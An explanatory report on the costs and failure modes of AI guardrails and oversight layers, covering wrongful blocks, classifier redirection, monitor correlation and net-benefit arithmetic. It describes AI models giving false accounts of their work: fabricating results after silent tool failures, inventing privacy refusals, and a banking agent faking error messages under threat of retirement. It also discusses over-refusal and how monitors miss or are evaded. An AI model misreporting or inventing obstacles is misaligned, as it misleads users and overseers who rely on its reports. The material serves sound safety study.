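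Repeated blocks can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These include requests stopped by its biology classifier, so a user whose program keeps resending a wrongly blocked biology question could pay for each attempt.

The simplest protection is to give a block its own label, separate from errors and empty results, and to pass that label all the way to the coordinator. Programs can then retry errors automatically but respond to a block by sending it to a person or starting a fresh session without the flagged text.

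Claude Code also limits how wrongful blocks spread between agents. Its classifier reviews the task before a main agent hands it to a helper agent, and reviews the helper's work at the end. If the second review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the helper's report but attaches a security warning, so a false alarm makes the main agent more cautious but doesn't waste an hour of work. The drawback is that a report from a hijacked helper also gets through, and protection then depends on the main agent heeding the warning.

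### What repeated denials reveal

After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Anthropic says users can't change either limit. The total accumulates through the session and resets only when it triggers a pause.

Anthropic has changed the rule for unattended runs since first describing it. It now leaves the action undone and lets Claude keep working instead of ending the process, so one misunderstanding no longer ends an overnight job. However, the limit no longer guarantees that a chain of blocks will end, so anyone who leaves an agent unattended needs a separate cap on time or spending.

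If false blocks were independent, they would almost never reach these limits. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance that three particular harmless actions are all blocked is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. In a session with 200 checked actions, the chance of three false blocks in a row is about one in 80,000. Reaching twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions on average.

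Now suppose that after each false block, the agent's next attempt has a 50% chance of being blocked for the same reason. The chance of three false blocks in a row somewhere in the session rises to about 18%. So when a session reaches the limit, the blocks usually share one cause. The agent may be persisting with something harmful, or the classifier may be missing a fact.

Anthropic says the second explanation is the usual one. By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online copies of the project linked to it. If the task involves uploading files to the company's cloud storage, the classifier may block every upload until someone lists that storage as trusted. Approving one upload by hand lets it through, but the next may be blocked for the same reason.

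### Passing the request to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected many flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Users see a notice when the older model answers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

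The rate varies widely around that average, from novelists who may never get the older model to virologists who may get it for almost every question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows that the rate reached 100% on one programming benchmark. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research because a large fraction of the questions in that work trigger the safeguards.

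When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a period of unavailability, it added a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards, flagged biology requests now go to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

A weaker answer from the older model is usually better than none, but the rest of the conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, switching back may trigger the classifier again. The older model also has its own safeguards and may refuse the redirected request.

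When an agent is switched in the middle of a task, a less capable model takes over the half-finished work. This could be harmless if the remaining steps are simple, but pausing may be safer if they are hard. Users can choose to have the agent pause instead by turning off automatic switching.

### Partial answers, context and appeals

A model can also answer part of a request. In the sedative case, it could explain how gradual tapering works in general and help the patient get a temporary prescription, but leave the exact doses to a doctor. Gringras points to OpenAI's "safe completions", a training method that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request looks dangerous. Partial help suits information better than actions, because a half-finished action, such as a database transfer, can be worse than none.

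If the guardrail is missing a fact, asking the user for it disrupts the task less than blocking. Users of Claude Code can clear many blocks by stating specifically what they want. "You can force-push" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, because it doesn't name the branch, and a specific approval normally covers only one action. Asking works because the person who answers is the one whose files are at risk. It works less well when the user may be an attacker. Anyone can claim to be a doctor, and the IatroBench results suggest that such a claim could be enough to change a model's answer.

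Appeals need to be quick, because an appeal route gives little protection if busy people put off using it. Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions, and Anthropic says a user can mark one for retry with a single key. Users can also add a trusted destination so that the same block does not recur. The clinicians in Strom's trial could also appeal by phoning the pharmacy, yet two of the four affected patients waited three days for a drug.

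When an agent can't continue, it should ideally undo what it has started. Guardrails can block this because undoing work often looks like destroying it. Anthropic's list of commands that the classifier blocks by default includes several that discard unsaved changes to a project. An agent that is blocked after editing ten files might therefore be blocked again when it tries to restore them. The classifier does let an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. A similar exception for an agent's own edits would help if the software can reliably tell them apart from the user's.

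Finding the block before the work begins is better still. In the database example, the agent could submit the whole transfer for approval first. Or it could copy the records and leave the originals alone until every copy has arrived, so that the old database still works if a guardrail stops the transfer halfway.

### When wrongful blocks are worth accepting

Some harms are so grave that preventing one justifies many wrongful blocks. The calculation for broken filters also works here, with the guardrail's precision p in place of the share of harmful requests. Blocking does more good than harm if the damage a correct block prevents (D) is more than (1 − p)/p times the damage a wrongful block causes (B). If only one flagged request in a hundred is harmful, D has to be more than 99 times B. For help with a biological weapon, D could be millions of times B.

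Anthropic argues that Fable 5 needs broad safeguards because the model could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere, the same question can be useful to a researcher and dangerous in other hands, and attackers have strong reasons to look for gaps. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also says it accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, so some of the wrongful blocks result from the early release and could become less common as the classifiers improve.

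The argument depends on D being the damage that the block itself prevents. A block prevents little if the requester can easily get the same help elsewhere. A free manual already explains to patients how to taper off sedatives, so refusing to discuss tapering withholds little dangerous knowledge, while a patient who stops too quickly can have seizures. Refusing to help design a virus can prevent much more damage if the model's help is hard to replace.

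Milder responses make broad safeguards easier to justify because they do less harm to legitimate users who are wrongly flagged. Suppose that preventing one misuse avoids 10,000 units of harm and refusing a legitimate request causes 100. Blocking is worthwhile if at least about 1% of flagged requests are harmful. If an older model answers flagged requests instead, and this reduces the harm to a legitimate user to 10, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

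B can also be reduced for the people it affects most. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers access to Fable 5 without the biology safeguards. The safeguards would still apply to other researchers.

In an interview with HCPLive after the trial, Strom similarly recommended that hospitals save hard blocks for cases with no acceptable alternative, such as an order for a pregnant woman to receive isotretinoin, a drug that can cause birth defects.

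## Safety instructions that lead models to misreport failures

Guardrail software can record why it blocked a request, but when a model itself declines one, the only record of the reason may be the model's own explanation, which can be false.

Suppose a hospital instructs an AI assistant to protect patients' privacy, stay in the role of a hospital assistant, and always reply to the user. A nurse asks for a patient's allergies. The records system has a silent failure, returning the usual success code with an empty field instead of an error. The honest reply is that the lookup returned nothing usable, but the instructions don't mention such a reply. The model may instead write that the patient has no known allergies, or that privacy rules prevent it from sharing them.

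The first reply could injure the patient. The second sends the nurse to get unnecessary permission while the fault goes unrepaired. The hospital's logs would show a successful lookup and a refusal, so the privacy instruction would appear to be working.

Silent failures are common. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, 2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed search filter, to 15 public research services. Eleven accepted at least one mistake without reporting an error. Some ignored the filter and counted everything, returning totals up to 691 times too large.

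### The effect of a privacy instruction

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested whether safety wording makes false policy excuses more likely. Singh built 12 simulated business tools for tasks such as looking up contracts, account balances and medical records. Each tool failed in four ways while still returning the success code: it gave an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code in place of the data, or a record with only an ID. Singh ran every combination of 30 routine requests, the four kinds of failure and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models), for a total of 480 runs.

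Another model sorted the replies into three classes: honest reports of a technical problem, fabrications that presented the failure as a real result, and invented policy refusals that blamed a privacy, legal or authorisation rule that did not apply.

Singh first gave four models a neutral instruction to be a helpful business assistant. Of the 396 usable replies, 43.2% were honest, 56.6% were fabrications and one (0.25%) was an invented refusal. Singh then repeated the runs with two added sentences telling the models to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. Invented refusals rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%, 95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%), and the rate increased in all four models.

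That is still a low rate. If one tool call in a hundred fails silently, it amounts to about one invented refusal in 2,500 calls. But nine of the 15 refusals involved the medical-record tool, which appeared in at most 32 runs, so more than a quarter of those runs ended in an invented refusal. None involved the financial or inventory tools. This clustering also makes the confidence interval too narrow, because the interval assumes independent runs and only two of the 30 requests used the medical-record tool.

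The models may not have invented these rules. The added sentences forbade sharing confidential information, and medical records are usually confidential, so the models may have applied a real instruction too broadly. Singh tested the models only with broken tools. If they also refuse when the record arrives intact, the wording causes over-refusal whether or not a tool has failed.

The fabrication rate is probably an overestimate because it includes replies such as "no transactions found" after an empty list, which many working systems return when nothing matches.

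Singh suggests that the invented refusals replaced fabrications. If so, the privacy wording changed the kind of harm more than the amount. A false privacy excuse may be less dangerous than a false report of no allergies. But Singh gives only the refusal rate for the second set of runs, so the total effect on misreporting is unknown.

### A banking agent with no honest way out

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a broader problem, "constraint-evasive fabrication", in which a model facing rules that no reply can satisfy invents an outside obstacle and presents it as fact.

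Rodríguez and colleagues first saw this in a test of a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o. After a user threatened that "the LLM connection will die", the agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error message. It resumed normal service when the user offered to verify their identity. The researchers say no such error existed in the system. The text closely resembles what a popular Python library prints when its retries run out, so a real fault is possible, although the memory addresses contain the letter "w", which real ones never do. The apparent crash did not recur in their controlled experiments.

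In those experiments, GPT-4o had to help a customer with a bill while a fixed rule kept it from opening the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers increased the pressure over nine levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only the rule that blocks the billing records |
| 1 | A threat to retire the agent |
| 2 | Permission to give plausible explanations |
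| 3 | Hints towards fabricated obstacles |
| 4 | A dashboard that warns of rule violations |
| 5 | Removal of all billing data, and detection of any break from the role |
| 6 | A statement that the agent does not know the bank's policies |
| 7 | A ban on retracting earlier claims, with examples to draw on |
| 8 | A customer who presents contrary evidence |

Pattern-matching rules and language models flagged none of the 420 turns at levels 0 to 4 as blaming an invented fault or restriction. At the lowest levels, the agent responded in other ways, such as revealing data, dropping its role or suggesting another department. Fabrication occurred in six of eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, starting between turns 11 and 32. It appeared in 14 of 240 turns (6%) at level 5 and 71 of 240 (30%) at level 7. One agent described a delayed "hand-off" between two record systems, although its instructions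 mentioned only a loading screen.

The sharp change between levels 4 and 5 depends partly on what the researchers counted as fabrication. At level 4, the agent already cited "audit restrictions" that its instructions did not contain, but the researchers counted no fabrications at that level. They counted the same excuse as fabrication at level 5.

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that recommended guardrails and routine outages together recreate levels 5 to 7. Companies do restrict agents' access to data and tell them to stay in role, and databases do time out, but the experiment never tested that combination alone. Because the levels build on one another, an agent at level 5 had already received a threat, permission to offer plausible explanations, and hints about how to do so. Few companies would write such instructions. The paper also lists escalation policies among the recommended guardrails,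 and a policy of passing difficult cases to a person normally gives the agent an honest alternative.

The researchers reply that real customers get frustrated too, and that their simulated customer only speeds this up. They accept that ordinary conversations may be too short for the effect to appear.

In a comparison across five divisions of the bank, agents in four divisions fabricated obstacles at level 5. The compliance officer did not, and its formal role allowed replies such as "I am not authorised to comment". Having an acceptable way to decline seems to have been enough to prevent fabrication.

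The researchers also gave the agent the correct balance partway through some conversations. At level 5, the agent used the balance when it received it before fabricating anything, but ignored it when it received it after three turns of fabrication. The researchers call this a "point of no return", but note that each of the six conditions had only one trial. The two trials at level 7 are especially hard to interpret because the agent had instructions not to retract its earlier claims.

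All of this evidence comes from one model, GPT-4o, and the researchers have not released their code or data. It shows that the model can invent obstacles when its instructions rule out honest replies and encourage false ones. Whether ordinary guardrails have the same effect remains untested.

### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Fukui's experiments on "alignment backfire" are relevant to whether safety wording can do harm more generally, though they involve no broken tools. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations of ten agents living in a fictional residential facility. Over 15 turns, events escalated to sexual coercion and punishment of those who resisted. Some or all of the agents received a safety instruction of about 200 tokens, always in English. It told them to refuse harmful or coercive scenarios, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure.

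Fukui measured the outcome with a "collective pathology index":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual words) − z(protective words)

Each z is the number of standard deviations above or below average. The first term counts utterances with text in parentheses or asterisks, which Fukui treats as private thought and a sign of withdrawal. The other two count utterances with words from fixed lists. If agents put more text in parentheses and nothing else changes, the index rises just as it would if they used more sexual language.

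With Llama 3.3 70B, giving all ten agents the instruction lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. The index fell in eight of the 16 languages, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, including Dutch, Italian and Japanese. Some of these increases were slight, and their combined increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

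The split comes entirely from the private-thought markers. The instruction's effect on sexual and protective language did not differ significantly between the two groups of languages. In Japanese, refusals were also more common with the instruction when the authority figure enforced silence (74% compared with 52%), though a later study with the same instruction found only 38%. A higher index may therefore mean only that the agents wrote more asides, not that they did more harm.

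The increase in Japanese did not recur with GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model. Fukui also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that an English instruction may work less well in a Japanese conversation. The reduction in English is better supported because all three models showed it, although the change in Qwen could be due to chance.

### Safety wording or a missing way to report failure

Fukui's study is the largest of the three but covers failure reports the least. Singh's study is the most relevant and compares the same requests with and without safety wording, but its main result rests on 15 replies. All three studies used simulated settings and models that are now old, and no independent group appears to have repeated Singh's comparison or the experiment with nine levels.

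Models also misreport failures without any safety wording. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests for which the tool always returned something unusable. When the instructions told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of replies gave an unsupported value or invented a reason for declining. Without that instruction, the share was 10.2%, including 1.7% that invented a reason for declining. That 10.2% is close to half Singh's rate with privacy wording, though the models and requests differ.

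The form of the failure mattered much more. Under the first instruction, 45.3% of replies were dishonest when the tool reported success but returned the placeholder "[REDACTED]", compared with none when it reported an error.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with four agents. Agents fabricated an answer in 17.3% of runs overall and in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data. One agent added up half the rows of a file and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

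Models can therefore misreport failures without safety wording, although such wording may influence which false explanation they give. There is stronger evidence that misreporting comes from unclear failures and the lack of a permitted way to report them. None of these studies tested privacy wording both with and without a permitted failure message, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Such a test would need more than 400 runs in each group to detect a fall in invented refusals from 4% to 1%.

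### Giving the model permission and evidence

The easiest remedy is to have the model report failures explicitly. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each reply with a status line, either "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counted as a failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without naming a failure status, only reduced them to 6.5%.

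None of the nine agent frameworks examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to three of them cut dishonest replies by half or more, to between 3.6% and 6.1%. Other software can also read the line. Nearly all replies marked "FAILED" were honest, while almost half of those without the line were fabrications.

Permission to report a failure works only if the model has some sign of the failure. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never make up a value. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not help when the data were incomplete.

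Dip and colleagues asked seven models to count records in a catalogue that silently mishandled part of each request. The models gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. The rate was 73.3% when they were allowed to answer "cannot be determined" and 70.1% when they were warned that the count had failed a check. With both the permission and the warning, it fell to 18.2%, but ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

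The most reliable method was to have the surrounding software withhold any count that failed the check. Wrong answers then fell to 1.7%, and in a separate test of three GPT-5.6 models they fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

The check compares two counts with a known total. Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples, and the agent asks how many came from women and how many did not. The two counts must add up to 120, for example 50 and 70. If the catalogue ignores the filter on sex, it returns 120 both times, and the total of 240 exposes the fault.

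This method usually leaves the user without an answer, though that is better than a wrong one. It also turns each query into at least three, which would add load to a service that is failing from overload. It can't detect a fault that keeps the totals consistent.

### Making tools report their own failures

Fixing the tool avoids much of this. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into explicit errors before the model sees them, but have not tested this. A small program between the tool and the model could return an error whenever a required field is missing. Empty lists are harder to handle, because the tool itself has to indicate whether the search found nothing or never ran.

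The error should also specify whether another attempt could help. In Singh's study, 66 of the 480 neutral runs reached the step limit, and the Llama models tended to keep retrying after the unfamiliar error code. As with a blocked request, this information has to reach every program that uses the reply.

### Checking the stated reason against the record

Logs can keep policy refusals separate from technical faults if the software, and not the model, records what happened. Each tool call gets a result code, and each policy refusal has to identify the rule behind it. Comparing this record with the model's reply shows which cases need attention:

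| Recorded tool result | Model gives an answer | Model cites a policy | Model reports a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Normal | Check that the rule exists | Possible invented fault |
| Failure | Possible fabrication | Possible invented refusal | Honest report |

Singh proposes an automatic check for invented refusals. It flags a reply if the tool's result was empty or malformed and the reply contains a term such as "privacy", "restricted" or "not authorized". In the neutral runs, it missed the one invented refusal, in which the model blamed the limits of its functions, and raised no false alarms on the other 395 replies. Singh gives no detection rate for the 15 later cases. The check would raise some false alarms at a company with real privacy rules.

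Kaynar and colleagues use a monitor that checks whether the main figures in an answer appear in the tool results, and recalculates sums and averages. It also uses a stronger model to guide the agent after visible errors. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

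The monitor reduced fabrication less when data was incomplete, from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. For one of the four agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, the monitor also lowered the share of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points. The monitor asks for a revision instead of blocking the answer, so an agent can recover from some mistaken objections.

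The reasons given to agents also need checking. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that greater caution can make agents more likely to accept fabricated reasons not to act. Checking warnings against independent records helped the agents complete legitimate tasks, as long as nobody had tampered with the records.

A truthful explanation can also help an attacker. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that someone could send many requests and work out an agent's hidden rules from the refusals. The user may need only a short, accurate statement, such as "I couldn't retrieve this record because of a technical fault", while engineers can find the details in the log.

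## Deciding whether to add a check, and testing it before it runs

Good limits make an oversight layer safer, but some layers are not worth running even with good limits. To decide whether to add a layer, a company can compare the harm it should prevent with the harm it is likely to cause.

### The net-benefit rule

A layer is worth keeping if, for the average action it checks,

πdD > fB + c + qL

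The left side is the benefit, which is the share of actions that are harmful (π) times the share of those the layer catches (d) times the damage each catch averts (D). The right side is the cost, which is the sum of three terms: the wrongful block rate (f) times the cost of a wrongful block (B), the running cost per action (c), and the chance per action that the layer itself fails (q) times the cost of that failure (L).

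Suppose one action in 2,000 is harmful, the layer catches 83% of these, and each catch averts $10,000 of damage. The benefit is 0.0005 × 0.83 × 10,000, or $4.15 per action. If the layer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions at $50 each, that costs $0.20. Running it costs $0.01. If it breaks down once in a million actions and each breakdown costs $1 million, that adds $1.00. The total cost is $1.21, so the company gains $2.94 per action. (The 83% and 0.4% come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's classifier, and the other figures are invented.)

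Now suppose the company switches to better agents, and only one action in 20,000 is harmful. The benefit falls to about $0.42 while the costs stay the same, so the layer loses about $0.80 per action. Eliminating wrongful blocks would lower the cost only to $1.01, which is still more than the benefit. But if engineers could switch the layer off fast enough to limit the cost of each breakdown to $100,000, the total cost would fall to $0.31 and the layer would be worth keeping.

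Limiting the breakdown also keeps the layer worthwhile when harmful actions are rarer. The break-even rate falls from about one harmful action in 6,900 with the original costs to about one in 27,000 with the smaller breakdown.

### Which terms are hard to estimate

A company can see the running cost on its bill and measure wrongful blocks in a week or two of ordinary work, but the other terms are harder to measure.

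A monitor's detection rate can look good because it includes requests the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect wording. The model behind the monitors answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. Among the indirect requests, a text classifier called Qwen3Guard flagged 55% of those the model refused, but only 26% of those it answered. The rule should use the 26%, because the model had already stopped the requests it refused. When Karne trained the classifier on the same requests in several wordings, its detection rate on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%.

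The chance that the layer fails is hard to measure because failures are rare. If a layer runs for n actions without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A company that handles 10,000 actions a day and goes a month without a failure can conclude only that failures are rarer than about one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, failures that cost $1 million each would average $10 per action, more than twice the layer's benefit. Limiting the cost of a failure by design is easier than proving that failures are rare.

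Rare catastrophes can reverse the result. Suppose one harmful action in 1,000 does $50 million of damage. The average damage per harmful action then rises from $10,000 to about $60,000. If one action in 20,000 is harmful, the benefit per action rises from $0.42 to $2.49, about twice the original costs. But at 10,000 actions a day, such a catastrophe would happen only about once in five and a half years. The company's records would probably contain no example, so nobody would know whether the layer catches 83% of catastrophes or none.

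Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the company or kill someone. In such cases it makes sense to set a maximum acceptable loss as well. The same applies to the layer's own failures. A repair agent that can delete databases may fail only as often as a monitor that can only write to a log, but its worst failure would do far more damage.

### Why a second layer adds less than the first

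If two layers each miss 17% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%. If they miss the same actions, the second layer adds nothing and the pair still misses 17%. In general, if each layer misses a share m, the pair misses m² + φm(1 − m), where φ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 17% and a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses about 10%.

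Meanwhile, wrongful blocks add up, to almost 0.8% of harmless actions for two layers at 0.4% each, unless they make the same mistakes.

Even an independent second layer has less to do, because it can add only what the first one missed. At one harmful action in 2,000, it catches another 14% of harmful actions, which is worth $0.71 per action. If it has the same costs as the first layer, that is a bad bargain at $1.21 but a good one at $0.31. The table adds the damage from missed actions to the cost of the layers:

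| Number of layers | Independent misses, $1 million breakdowns | Independent misses, $100,000 breakdowns | Identical misses, $100,000 breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | $2.06 | $1.16 | $1.16 |
| 2 | $2.56 | $0.76 | $1.47 |
| 3 | $3.65 | $0.95 | $1.78 |

Two layers are best only if their misses are independent and their breakdowns are cheap. Otherwise one is best.

### How often AI defences miss the same cases

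Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for guardrails that check agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which deserved blocking. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, with four language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

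Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When a referral to a person was counted as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

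A layer's accuracy when tested alone did not predict how much it added to the whole system. An extra pack of rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the judges would have stopped every additional dangerous action it caught anyway.

These results favour combining different kinds of check, with some reservations. Yang also developed the rules and most of the test material. The rules missed 53% on a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that they did not cover well. On another team's test set, where every layer missed most of the dangerous commands, the rules and judges overlapped much more. An attacker who knows the rules can also write a command that none of them matches.

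Even a committee of different models improves reliability less than its size suggests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by twelve models, in which a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently.

Some of the overlap may come from the cases rather than the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small, older chat model, Vicuna-7B. They ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For the 15 pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, the correlation between which requests got through ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack against the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.62. Some requests got through easily whichever safeguard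 was in place, so the experiment can't show that any two safeguards themselves share a weakness.

A company that buys both safeguards is harmed when they fail together, whatever the cause, so how well the safeguards work in combination matters more than why they fail together. The strongest single safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, let 3% of attacks succeed and left 26% of harmless requests unanswered. With all seven safeguards, 83% of harmless requests went unanswered and 2% of attacks succeeded, a drop from 3% that could be due to chance.

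Adding up the separate results would have predicted 60%. The stack also refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone, because some safeguards change the prompt that the others receive. The harmless requests were designed to closely resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. A different attack got past the strongest safeguard 19% of the time, so the 3% is not a general measure of its strength.

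Stacking monitors can even reduce detection if a company limits total false alarms, because each monitor then has to flag fewer requests. In Karne's experiment, with false positives limited to 1%, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. All seven monitors together missed 184 under the same limit. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

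### Sagan's argument about redundancy

After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

One problem is that a single cause can defeat all the protections at once. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all power, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be an insider working for the attackers. Backups can also share a weakness. Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident cut them all. Three AI guardrails that depend on the same login service can likewise all fail if that service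 does.

Sagan's second concern was shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to catch the problem. The third was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected, as when seat belts lead to more aggressive driving. In the example with one harmful action in 2,000, the guardrail's net benefit disappears if the team's trust in it makes harmful actions about four and a half times as common.

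Norman adds that dedicated workers will get around a check that keeps them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. Users who turn off Claude Code's permission prompts may be doing something similar.

Researchers disagree about how much these effects matter. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's result on shirking depends heavily on how much each added guard is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the reduction is 5%, adding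 guards brings the force close to 100%.

Bunn pointed out that no public data could show which version was right. More guards may also help each other, since a larger force can require two people for any critical task and is less likely to run from an attack. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. In the simulation, common causes made security worse as the force grew, and shirking strengthened that effect. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the system more vulnerable to a common cause. Because the simulation was built from Sagan's assumptions, it can test his logic but not how strong the effects are in practice.

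### When nobody in a team of agents is responsible

Teams of AI agents show a pattern that resembles shirking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

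The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. The researchers tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model performs alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same model will behave.

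On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of it. They explained much less of the gap in the recommender job. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them.

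Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coding agents that reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job.

The best single remedy was making one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, this raised the team's score by 26 points on average. A safety specification written by the manager raised it by 15, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did no more testing than before. Using both raised it by 32 points, to slightly above a single agent's score. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender job, although teams of Opus 4.6 still scored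 8 points below a single agent.

The study covered only Claude models, and a higher safety score also meant treating more patients at greater expense. Still, it suggests that a company with several oversight layers should make one person or agent responsible for their combined effect instead of adding another reviewer. That owner needs the authority to change or remove a layer. An agent in this role also needs limits on which files it can edit, because it could damage any file it has access to change.

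### Listing what the layer needs and what it can do

The outages at OpenAI, Cloudflare, Google and AWS suggest a sequence of tests for a new oversight layer. Engineers first spend an afternoon listing every system the layer depends on, every action it can take, and how people would switch it off.

The list should also name who can act when something goes wrong. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A company can stop every agent only in the first case. A company whose guardrail sends blocked work back to a supplier's agent may need to agree with the supplier on who ends a loop.

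Deployment should stop if the off switch depends on something the layer could bring down, as it did in OpenAI's outage. It should also stop if the layer can take irreversible actions without a limit on how often, or if nobody has the authority to turn the layer off.

### Running the layer without power to act

Next, the layer runs on real work and records what it would have done, without blocking or changing anything. With 10,000 actions a day and a false positive rate of 0.4%, a week produces about 280 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12% if the errors are independent.

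A week is far too short to measure detection, because if one action in 20,000 is harmful, a week would include only three or four harmful actions. Engineers can add planted examples of harmful actions that never run. If the layer catches 83 out of 100, its true detection rate on such examples is probably between 74% and 89%. People outside the team that runs the layer should design these tests, as Bunn recommends for guards.

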